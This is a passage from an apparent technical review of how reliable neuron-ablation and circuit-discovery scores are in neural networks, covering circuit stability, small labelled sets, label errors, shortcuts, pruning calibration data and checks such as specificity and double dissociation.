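| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, gifts | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gifts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, gifts | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verbs | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verbs | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
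| GPT-2 small, verbs | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 have about 72% of their edges in common. GPT-2's circuit for verbs inflates this average, because it apparently consisted of a single edge that was the same every time. In the five cases with all three kinds of change, the index averages 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

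Oddly, new datasets changed the circuits less than the bootstrap did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that changing the prompts affects the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the individual edges. But two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap draws of the same size, so the datasets in the two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as size or difficulty. For Llama-3.2-1B on the gift task, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on only 15% with new datasets.

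Stable circuits did not always match the full model's behaviour. On verbs, the overlap for Llama-3.2-1B was among the highest in the bootstrap experiment, yet its circuits disagreed with the full model on 80% of prompts.

The search settings also mattered. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. Only 464 edges appeared in any of them, and only seven appeared in more than 80%. In another experiment, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words in the prompts, at levels from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between them varied most at a level of about 0.2.

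They recommend reporting the average Jaccard index from at least 100 bootstrap draws, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their own bootstrap experiment, only the single-edge circuit would meet this threshold. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 6/8 = 0.75, while replacing five edges of a 50-edge circuit lowers it only to 45/55 = 0.82.

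Wu and colleagues found that a better gradient score makes circuits more stable. They drew four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and compared conductance with the mixed method. The circuits from different sets overlapped more with conductance, or at least about as much. The team ran this test within each sentence template because different templates led to different circuits.

A circuit that works well on average can appear to fail badly on single examples. A common measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, and this ratio becomes very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. On one example, the measured error rose from 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges to about 80 for a circuit with more edges. Percentage losses per example have the same problem, so it is safer to average the raw changes before dividing.

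The Jaccard values don't apply to neuron groups. A circuit search selects a few edges from tens of thousands, whereas a researcher who scores 100 fixed groups has far fewer near-ties and doesn't have to select among the groups. The index also measures only which edges are in the circuit, so a tiny change in an edge's score can affect it as much as a large one. But choosing the neurons that respond most to a class, or the ten highest-scoring groups, involves the same kind of cut-off.

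### Keeping only the neurons that recur

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tested a remedy on ResNet-101, an image classifier. They looked for the neurons important to each of 100 ImageNet classes, using only 50 images per class. The candidates were 3,840 channels in four layers, and the basic method kept the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

Their procedure deletes each of the 50 images with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20, and chooses the channels again. It does this 1,000 times. It keeps a channel if the results show that the channel would be chosen more than 95% of the time, and rejects it if they show that it would be left out more than 95% of the time. The rest are undecided and stay out of the circuit. A Bonferroni correction covers the 3,840 decisions. Because the scores for each image can be stored, the procedure takes only about 2.4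 times as long as choosing the channels once.

With these settings, Anani and colleagues can prove with 99.9% confidence that the decisions would stay the same if one image were added to the 50, or if any one of them were removed or replaced. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the decisions would stay the same with 50 new images. The procedure uses separate random deletions to propose each decision and to test it, but both sets of deletions are made from the same 50 images.

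They then set all channels outside the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on the class in question. The best circuits from the basic method kept 70% of the channels and reached 83% accuracy. The best stable circuits kept 34% and reached 95%, while the full network reached 78%. The ImageNet figures come from the same images used to choose the channels, so they may be too high.

Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The full network scored 7%, the basic circuits 60% and the stable circuits 94%. They take this as evidence that the stable channels represent the class better. But the gain on a single class could also come from a shifted threshold, and only tests on images from other classes would show which explanation is right. Leaving borderline neurons undecided is still sensible with only 50 images, because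 it avoids claims that depend on one or two of them.

### A successful intervention with ten examples

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used ten labelled examples to choose neurons whose removal improved several language models, even though all these calculations suggest that ten should be useless. They looked for neurons that drive confident answers through shortcuts learned in training that don't help with a new task.

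Their method first scores every neuron by integrated gradients. This step needs no labels because it uses the model's own top answer in place of the correct one. The method then removes the highest-scoring neurons from one layer. It chooses the layer and the share of neurons to remove by trying each combination and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on the same ten examples, which requires their labels.

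Ali and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and SST2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. The table gives the accuracy on separate test sets.

| Examples used | BoolQ | SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.5% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 76.2% | 92.9% |

Removing random neurons left accuracy on both tests almost unchanged. This comparison is fair only if the random removals used the same search over layers and shares.

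Ten examples gave the best results here, but the advantage over 20 is small, about six of the 872 test sentences on SST2. Ali and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ with five random choices of examples. Using more examples made accuracy more consistent but not higher. The average was 82.9% with 10 examples, 82.6% with 50 and 82.4% with 100, while the standard deviation between choices fell from 0.65 points to 0.05 and 0.02.

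The search over layers is a clear case of selection bias. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and with at least eight shares to try in each, there were at least 256 combinations. Accuracy on ten examples can take only 11 values. For SST2, the original model got two of the ten examples wrong, and removing neurons from layer 10 corrected both, an apparent gain of 20 points. On the test set, the error rate fell from 11.1% to 6.5%, a gain of less than 5 points. Layer 10 was also the best layer on the test set, so the ten examples were good enough for choosing a layer, but they overstated the benefit by a factor of four.

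The success doesn't show that the neurons' scores were accurate, either. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 10% to 35% of the neurons in a layer (about 1,400 to 5,000) raised accuracy on BoolQ from 75.2% to above 80%, so the exact choice can hardly have mattered. A rough ranking is enough for such large sets. If the estimated scores correlated at 0.7 with the true ones, the top quarter by estimated score would include about 60% of the true top quarter, compared with 25% for a random choice.

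Because the scores measure how strongly a neuron supports the model's top answer, right or wrong, they also don't measure harm. Accuracy on the ten examples was the only test of whether removing the top neurons helped. Ali and colleagues report accuracy after removal but not whether different sets of ten examples gave the same top neurons. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits can perform similarly but have few parts in common. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for the years task disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but one had 28 edges, the other had 10, and they shared only three.

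Ali and colleagues could tell that the intervention had worked because they had hundreds or thousands of labelled test examples for each task. Someone with only the ten SST2 examples would have seen accuracy rise from 80% to 100%. That rise comes from two corrected answers and no new errors, which give an exact p-value of 0.5 even before correcting for the 256 combinations.

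## How the choice of labelled examples changes the scores

Standard errors, corrections and bootstraps account only for random variation. If the labelled examples are not a random sample of the inputs the classifier will run on, adding more of the same kind only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### The mix of classes

The labelled set may contain the classes in the wrong proportions. With two classes, the overall accuracy score is

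s = π_A × s_A + π_B × s_B

where π_A and π_B are the classes' shares of the set and s_A and s_B the class scores. The table shows two groups whose class scores stay the same while the mix changes.

| | Class score on A | Class score on B | Overall score, 50% A | Overall score, 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Group 1 looks four times as important as group 2 on the balanced set, but less than half as important as group 2 on the other set. Both results are correct for the set they were measured on, but at most one of the sets can have the same mix of examples as the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

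The researcher can correct for this without new labels by computing a score for each class and weighting the scores by the class shares expected in use. With this weighting, a balanced set can give a more precise overall score than a random sample. If class A makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 200 usually contains between 12 and 28 examples of it, and the overall score of group 1 has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 100 examples of each class and the right weights, the standard error is about 0.5 points. The balanced set is less precise if ablating a group spoils answers only on the common class. For a group whose ablation spoiled 40% of the answers on B and none on A, the standard error would be 4.4 points with the balanced set and 3.4 with the random sample.

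Weighting the class scores doesn't help if the examples within a class are unusual. If every picture of class A came from the same camera, the score for A would be based only on pictures from that camera.

### Wrong labels

In a task with two classes, suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the example. A network with a true accuracy of P then appears to have an accuracy of

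(1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) × P

If a fraction e of the labels in a two-class dataset is wrong, the measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e) × the true accuracy. The first e is the same for the intact and the ablated network, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the measured score is the true score times 1 − 2e. With 5% of labels wrong, a true score of 10 points shrinks to 9. The score shrinks less with more classes, because a wrong answer is less likely to match the wrong label. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, it shrinks by about 6%.

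Random label errors shrink every group's score by the same factor, so they don't favour one group over another, but they do make effects harder to detect. If ablation changes 10% of answers, detecting a 4-point drop takes about 600 examples with these labels, compared with 480 if all the labels are right.

Label errors are more harmful when they cluster in hard examples. Only examples where ablation changes the model's answer affect the score, so only the error rate among those examples matters. These are mostly examples near the boundary between classes, which people are also more likely to mislabel.

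If 10 of 200 examples are mislabelled and an ablation turns 20 right answers into wrong ones, the true score is 20/200, or 10 points. If one of those 20 examples is mislabelled, its change counts as an improvement, and the score falls to (19 − 1)/200, or 9 points. If five are mislabelled, the score is 5 points, and if all 10 mislabelled examples are among the 20, it is zero. Because groups affect different examples, label errors concentrated in one group's examples can also change the ranking.

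Only the labels of the changed examples need checking, which means 20 labels here instead of 200. The person who checks them shouldn't know which network gave which answer. All 20 need checking, because a researcher who looked only at the apparent improvements would find errors that lower the score and miss those that raise it.

Checking the labels may not reveal errors that follow a rule. If annotators labelled every husky in the training data as a wolf, the network probably learned to do the same. When the same annotators label the test images, ablating the neurons that cause this mistake lowers measured accuracy, so the neurons look useful. A second annotator who also mistakes huskies for wolves won't catch the error.

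### Shortcuts in the labelled set

A score can be ambiguous even when every label is correct. If every cow in the labelled set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can use the background to identify the animal. Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. For example, a network in the study by Cao and colleagues labelled pink petals as bees.

Consider a network that answers "cow" when

3 × background + 2 × shape > 0

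and "camel" otherwise. The background value is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the shape value is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. One neuron group supplies the first value and another supplies the second. The table shows what happens to the margin when a researcher sets either group to zero.

| | Cow on grass, camel on sand | Cow on sand, camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the intact network | 5 | −1 |
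| Fall in margin without the background group | 3 | −3 |
| Fall in margin without the shape group | 2 | 2 |

On the usual pictures, both groups get positive scores, and the scores don't show which group responds to the background. On the unusual pictures, removing the background group raises the margin, while removing the shape group still lowers it. Accuracy is even less informative on the usual pictures, where both groups score zero because either one is enough to give the right answer. On the unusual pictures, the intact network is always wrong, and removing the background group corrects every answer.

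To distinguish the two explanations, the set therefore needs examples of all four combinations of animal and background, with each combination scored separately. Averaging all four scores would hide the result again, because the background group's 3 and −3 would cancel out.

If the unusual pictures make up 2% of the population, a random sample of 200 will include only about four. The researcher has to search for more or make them, for example by pasting cows onto sand. Pasting leaves traces that could also affect the network, so the researcher should also paste some cows onto new patches of grass and some camels onto new patches of sand.

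Deliberately varying a feature, such as the background, works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Adding examples from a different source can help with shortcuts nobody has thought of, because an accidental link between a class and another feature may not exist in both sources.

### One task in several wordings

With text inputs, the network may rely on different components depending on the phrasing. Wu and colleagues studied this with their conductance-based circuit search. Its results varied less across samples than those of the older method, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well, so the steadier results did not come from picking irrelevant connections.

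For the verb agreement task, they used sentence templates, which are fixed patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. One template produces fragments like "The teachers next to the parents", and another produces ones like "The teachers that the parent". They took 1,000 sentences from different templates, found a separate circuit for each sentence, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits.

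In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group and almost none between groups. Noise from basing circuits on single sentences doesn't explain the difference between groups, because it would have made circuits within a group differ just as much. Wu and colleagues also found that the template affected the circuits in Pythia-160M and for the gift task.

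In one example, a circuit found on one sentence failed on another. For the fragment "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect one. The circuit found on that sentence gave a difference of 0.07, but a circuit found on a sentence about senators watching television gave −0.22, so it favoured the incorrect form. The reverse swap worked much better. On the senators sentence, the full model's difference was 0.35, and the circuit from the teachers sentence gave 0.26.

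The split was less sharp in models trained on Python code. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a comparable model trained to have mostly zero weights, whereas two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. Circuits from different templates therefore shared roughly half of their edges.

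Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their verb results support this better than their code results, where the half shared between templates could be a common core. Both results give reason to doubt that a score from one template applies to another. If only one template in ten relies on a neuron group, the group's overall score is a tenth of its score on that template.

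These findings seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. One reason both can be right is that Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Suppose half of the sentences use one set of 20 edges and the other half use 20 different edges. Two sentences from different halves then have circuits with no overlap, but averaging the scores over the dataset and keeping the top 40 edges gives a circuit that contains both sets. Paraphrasing might move many sentences from one half to the other, but the average would stay much the same as long as the proportions did.

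The tasks also differed. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts, which all consisted of "The" and a noun, so their figure of 0.80 comes only from the gift and years tasks. The sharpest split in the other study was on verbs. High overlap after paraphrasing therefore shows that the average circuit is stable for a given mix of wordings, but the model may still process individual wordings differently.

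### Calibration data in pruning

Research on pruning language models offers much more evidence on how the choice of examples affects importance scores. Many pruning methods run a small set of texts, called calibration data, through the model and use the resulting activations to decide which weights to keep. These texts usually have no labels to get wrong, but they can differ from the texts the model will process later.

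In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in each layer by an importance score based on activations, then ranked them again using different calibration texts. The median rank correlation was 0.98 when the new texts came from the same source, but 0.62 when they switched between Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. More text from the same source could raise the first correlation by at most 0.02 and would do little to raise the second. Some neurons kept nearly the same rank after the switch, while others moved a long way. These scores did not come from ablation, so ablation scores might change more or less.

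Interest in calibration data began with studies of pruned models' accuracy. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, tested the common view that the choice of texts hardly matters. They drew ten separate sets of 128 texts from each of five sources and used them to compress nine language models. When they removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights with the pruning method SparseGPT, accuracy on one reasoning test ranged from 52.7% to 61.7% across the ten sets from one source. This test has few questions, which exaggerates the range.

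Accuracy averaged over all the tests was much steadier, with a standard deviation of about half a point between sets from the same source. Changing the source could make a larger difference. Vicuna-7B averaged 52.7% with news articles and 56.3% with a filtered collection of web pages. But with another pruning method, Wanda, LLaMA-7B scored between 52.2% and 52.7% with every source.

The differences grow when more weights are removed. Liu and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), among others, as showing that the choice of calibration data can then matter more than the choice of pruning method. As a remedy, Ji and colleagues proposed having the model generate its own calibration texts and keeping those with a suitable level of predictability.

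*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared this remedy with several others. Each test used SparseGPT with 128 texts to remove 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of the original model's performance that remained.

| Calibration texts | General language and knowledge | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
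| Web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| Maths problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| The model's own texts, filtered (Ji and colleagues) | 56.2 | 85.3 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 44.3 |
| Equal parts of all four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The choice of calibration texts hardly changed the commonsense scores, but using web pages left the model almost unable to write code. Averages over all four abilities can also hide such differences. When Xu and colleagues used Wanda with calibration texts from one source at a time, the four sources gave averages between 34.0 and 34.9, but their scores differed by about 7 points on general tests and on code.

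The mixed texts came from the same four areas as the tests, which gave them an advantage. Xu and colleagues report that they also did better than web pages on tests that played no part in choosing the texts. Their lead was 4.6 points with 30% of the weights removed and 18.8 points with 60% removed.

*GRASPrune* (2026) found that LLaMA-2-7B was only moderately sensitive to the choice of calibration data, with average accuracy between 59.4% and 62.1% across three sources. Its accuracy tests mostly covered commonsense and simple science, however, which makes this result less reassuring. In a related experiment, switching the calibration data from Wikipedia to the Penn Treebank lowered average accuracy from 61.4% to 58.6% but made the model far better at predicting Penn Treebank text, with perplexity (lower is better) falling from 48 to 15.

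Sensitivity to the choice of examples also depends on the task and the model. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that accuracy on sentiment classification varied a good deal with the calibration data, while accuracy on judging whether two sentences mean the same was fairly stable. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested ShortGPT, a method that removes whole layers. In Qwen3-8B, ShortGPT tended to remove early layers first when calibrated on maths problems, but mainly middle or later ones when calibrated on ordinary books. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order was stable. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that ShortGPT removed the same layers whichever dataset it used, but that another method, SliceGPT, was highly sensitive to the dataset. Stable scores in one network are therefore weak evidence of stable scores in another.

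### Building a small set

A researcher who can label only 200 examples should decide in advance which differences matter most. For the cows and camels, the set could have 50 pictures of each combination of animal and background. For a sentence classifier, it could use two or three wordings, with equal numbers of examples from each class in each wording.

Balancing every combination of feature values quickly becomes impractical. Five features with two values each have 32 combinations, so a dataset of 200 examples has only about six for each. Balancing the features in pairs is enough. Each value of a feature then appears equally often with each class and with each value of every other feature, and every comparison can use all 200 examples, 100 on each side.

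Scores for subsets are less precise than the overall score. If 10% of answers switch, the standard error is about 2.2 points for all 200 examples, 3.2 for half of them, and 4.5 for the difference between two halves. That difference must be about 13 points for a test to detect it with 80% power, so the dataset is large enough to detect a strong dependence on the background or the wording but not a slight one. Testing many subsets also requires the same corrections as testing many groups of neurons.

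Several versions of one example are useful for comparing wordings because the content stays the same, but they are not independent. If a researcher writes 50 sentences in four wordings each, a bootstrap should resample the 50 sentences and keep the four versions of each together.

Random control groups should also have a score for each subset. Any ablation may do more damage on pictures of cows on sand because the intact network's margins are smaller there, so a group's score on those pictures is informative only if it differs from its controls' scores on the same pictures.

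The results should include each subset's score, the number of examples behind it, and the weights used for the overall score. If the mix of classes in use is unknown, the overall score should be given as a range rather than a single number. In the first example, group 1's overall score is between 4 and 20 points if class A makes up 10% to 50% of the inputs.

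## What a score does and does not say about a group's role

Suppose the labelled set is so large and so well chosen that every score is exact. Ablating group G lowers accuracy on class A by 30 points, and ablating random control groups does almost no harm. The natural conclusion is that G's role is to recognise A. But this follows only with four further assumptions:

1. The damage comes from losing G's information about the input, and not from the unusual activations that replaced it.
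2. G does little for other classes or tasks.
3. G's information is about the features that distinguish A, and not about something else the network needs in order to use those features.
4. G does most of the recognising itself, and isn't just one link in a chain that fails when any link breaks.

A careful choice of replacement value reduces the risk from unusual activations. The remaining assumptions can be false however exact the score is.

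### Groups that look like class detectors

Some groups supply a general signal that every class needs. Consider a network that sorts pictures of ten kinds of animal, with equal numbers of each. It recognises an animal if

gain × evidence > 1

In daylight pictures, the evidence for the right animal is 2 and group G sets the gain to 1. In night pictures, the evidence is 0.5, so G raises the gain to 4. The product of evidence and gain is 2 in both cases, and the network is always right.

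Now suppose that 90% of the owl pictures show night scenes, but only 5% of the pictures of each other animal do. The mean gain is then about 1.4. Replacing G's output with this mean makes the product 2.8 for daylight pictures and 0.7 for night pictures, so the network misses every animal at night. Accuracy falls by 90 points on owls and by 5 on each other class. G corrects for darkness in pictures of any animal, but these scores make it look like an owl group. A researcher could discover this by scoring the night pictures of other animals separately.

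A group can also serve several unrelated classes. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, removing one neuron reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. On a labelled set with ambulances but no tow trucks or bottles, that neuron would appear to serve only ambulances. Such sharing is probably common, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, so unrelated features end up in the same component.

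Other groups only keep later layers in their normal range. Suppose a neuron near the output receives the sum

e + b + g

where e is the evidence, −1 for class A and +1 for class B. The background level b is 0 on half of the pictures of each class and 10 on the other half. Group G supplies g = −b, which cancels the background. The network answers B if the sum is above zero and A otherwise, so it is always right.

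Setting G to zero leaves the sum at 9 or 11 whenever the background is 10, and the network then answers B. Accuracy on A falls from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on B stays at 100%. G therefore appears to be a group for recognising A, although its activations contain no information about the class. Mean ablation doesn't solve the problem, because with g fixed at −5 the answer depends only on the background, and accuracy falls to 50% on both classes.

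### When a score near zero is misleading

A score near zero also does not prove that a group has no role, because redundancy, self-repair or gaps in the labelled set can hide the group's role.

The important parts can also differ from one example to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this by ablating features in the language model Gemma 2 2B as it named the recipient of a gift. Features here are patterns of activation that a separate network had learned to detect. Ablating the 256 features that were important on at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. The study concludes that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A fixed group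 of features can therefore score zero on a task that depends entirely on features of the same kind.

A score near zero also means little if the intact network can't do the task. The same model got 51% right on a true-or-false logic task, where guessing gives 50%, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy by much.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody knows the true roles of neurons in a large network, so these inferences cannot be checked against them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand at every level. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They damaged each of the processor's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether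 the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specific to any game. The usual logic is therefore wrong to assign the 186 transistors in the second row a role in one particular game, and the pattern of failures is unlikely to hold for other games. The 1,565 transistors in the first row aren't necessarily idle. Some may matter only later in a game or in other programs, and forcing a transistor on has no effect if it is already on whenever it matters.

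*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made a similar point with a parable. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. The ones that no longer display video properly all have damage to the video card, so she concludes, correctly, that the card is necessary for video. She still doesn't know how the computer works, but her result is better than the transistor result because a video card is a real unit with a single purpose. Jonas and Kording accept that lesioning a larger circuit, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they don't count this as understanding. For neural networks, the comparison is a reason to score groups that other evidence already suggests belong together.

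Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the paper controversial. One objection, which Jonas and Kording raise themselves, is that a processor is not a brain, and brains seem far more redundant and robust. Artificial networks resemble brains in this respect, since removing one neuron rarely stops them from working, whereas 44% of the single lesions in the processor stopped all three games. Ablation scores are also graded, so they contain more information than whether a game starts. But these differences don't remove the basic problem that each game was a behaviour that needed many operations. Jonas and Kording expect that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation. For a classifier, the nearest equivalent is a labelled set whose examples differ in only one feature, such as the background.

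### What ablation shows that activity cannot

The other methods that Jonas and Kording tried were no better at finding roles. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as if they were responsible for it. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. Their activity probably differed between stages of the game.

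Ablation at least tests whether the network depends on a group. Barrett and colleagues recommend it for this reason, since a clear response to a class doesn't show that the response matters. They report that the correlation Zhou and colleagues found between a neuron's selectivity and its largest class score has a magnitude of only about 0.22.

Ablation can also reveal a dependence that activity doesn't. In the background-level example, a probe could not predict the class from G's activations because they are unrelated to the class, but ablation shows that the network depends on G.

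An exact score supports a limited causal claim, that this network does worse on these inputs when G is ablated with this replacement value. The claim is true whatever G's role is. Further checks can narrow down that role by ruling out other explanations.

| Check | What the researcher does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Measures the harm to other classes and tasks | G supplies something that all of them need |
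| Sufficiency | Keeps G and ablates the groups around it | G is only one link in a chain |
| Double dissociation | Looks for another group with the opposite pattern of harm | Class A is simply easier to disrupt |
| Random network | Repeats the analysis on random weights | The pattern would appear without training |
| Retraining | Trains the ablated network further | Only G can do this work |

### Harm to other tasks

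*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) reports a large test of specificity on five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights each. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, naming the recipient of a gift, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

The researchers used gradients to score every unit in the model on each of 1,000 examples per task, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the units, which they called components, and once with individual neurons. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

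They calculated three quantities:

- Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy with a random control set ablated minus the accuracy with the task's circuit ablated, divided by the intact accuracy. The control has the same size and the same mix of units, and comes from outside the circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop on that task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

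The researchers used two gradient methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching, the second of which passes scores back through the network using modified rules. They also repeated the ablations, replacing each unit's activation with its mean on altered prompts instead of with zero. The table gives medians for consistency and means for the other measures.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
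|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of components were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to it. Ablating the addition circuit, for example, might reduce accuracy on the science questions as much as ablating the science circuit would. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but they weren't consistent because few neurons were important on most examples of a task. Ablating with the mean instead of zero changed neither conclusion. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons.

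The lack of specificity comes largely from overlap between the circuits of different tasks. With integrated gradients, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that the two gradient methods found for the same task overlapped much less, with an index of 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 blocks of neurons and three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, whatever the task. Researchers call such a head an attention sink. Its ablation score on any one task would suggest a role in that task, but the head appears to be general-purpose, like the group that corrects for darkness.

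Part of the low specificity in the component results, however, may just mean that the groups were too large. When Llama-3.2-3B did addition, the average example's circuit from integrated gradients included all 28 of the model's blocks of neurons. That left no blocks outside the circuit for a matching random control, and removing every block would presumably ruin any task. Neurons and attention heads outside the shared part are a fairer test.

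The researchers also ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Ablating those for addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablation hurt performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. So being in one circuit but not another was a poor sign that a component had a role specific to that task.

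Using features instead of neurons made little difference to specificity in Gemma 2 2B. The average gap was 28.3% of intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits had only a tenth as many units. The study did not test larger models or multi-step tasks, where the results might differ.

How well a test measures specificity depends on its comparison tasks. The 186 transistors whose removal disabled only one of three games would probably not have seemed specific to that game if more games had been tested. The comparison classes should therefore include some that share a suspected general feature with A, such as other animals at night.

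### Keeping only the group

A group can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, as when two redundant groups can each do the task alone. It can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when the task needs both groups. The group that corrects for darkness, for example, is necessary for most owl pictures but not sufficient for any of them, because without the rest of the network it has no evidence to amplify.

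A researcher tests sufficiency by keeping G's normal activations and ablating the other neurons. It makes sense to ablate only those in the same layer, since ablating earlier or later layers would cut G off from its inputs or from the output.

Accuracy on A alone is misleading here too, because G would seem sufficient if the damaged network answered A every time. The AUC avoids this problem.

G may not be the only group that can pass this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general problem overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Better statistics can't distinguish between these mechanisms if they all fit the available measurements equally well. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations, or using interventions that give different results for each. For neuron groups, this means listing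 every sufficient group, and perhaps swapping activations between chosen inputs to see which input differences each group carries.

### Two groups with opposite patterns of harm

Suppose ablating group G₁ lowers accuracy by 20 points on class A and by 2 on class B. G₁ may be specific to A, or the network's margins may be smaller on A, so that any disturbance harms A more. If ablating another group, G₂, lowers accuracy by 2 points on A and by 20 on B, smaller margins on A can't explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to compare patients with different lesions.

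Opposite patterns still don't show that each group recognises a class. Imagine that the animal network also has a group that corrects for glare, and that most polar bears in the dataset stand on bright snow. Ablating the group that corrects for darkness would mainly impair recognition of owls, and ablating the one that corrects for glare would mainly impair recognition of polar bears. The groups have different roles, as the double dissociation suggests, but neither recognises a particular animal. Likewise, in Jonas and Kording's experiment, any two transistors whose removal disabled different games would form a double dissociation.

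Averages can hide which pairs of tasks dissociate. The large specificity gap for neurons in the May 2026 study doesn't hold for every task. Ablating the neuron circuit for naming the recipient didn't change accuracy on that task. The easy and hard science questions also shared many neurons, so two tasks that a researcher considers different may not be different inside the network.

### The same analysis on a random network

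In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and they meant the result as a warning against doing so.

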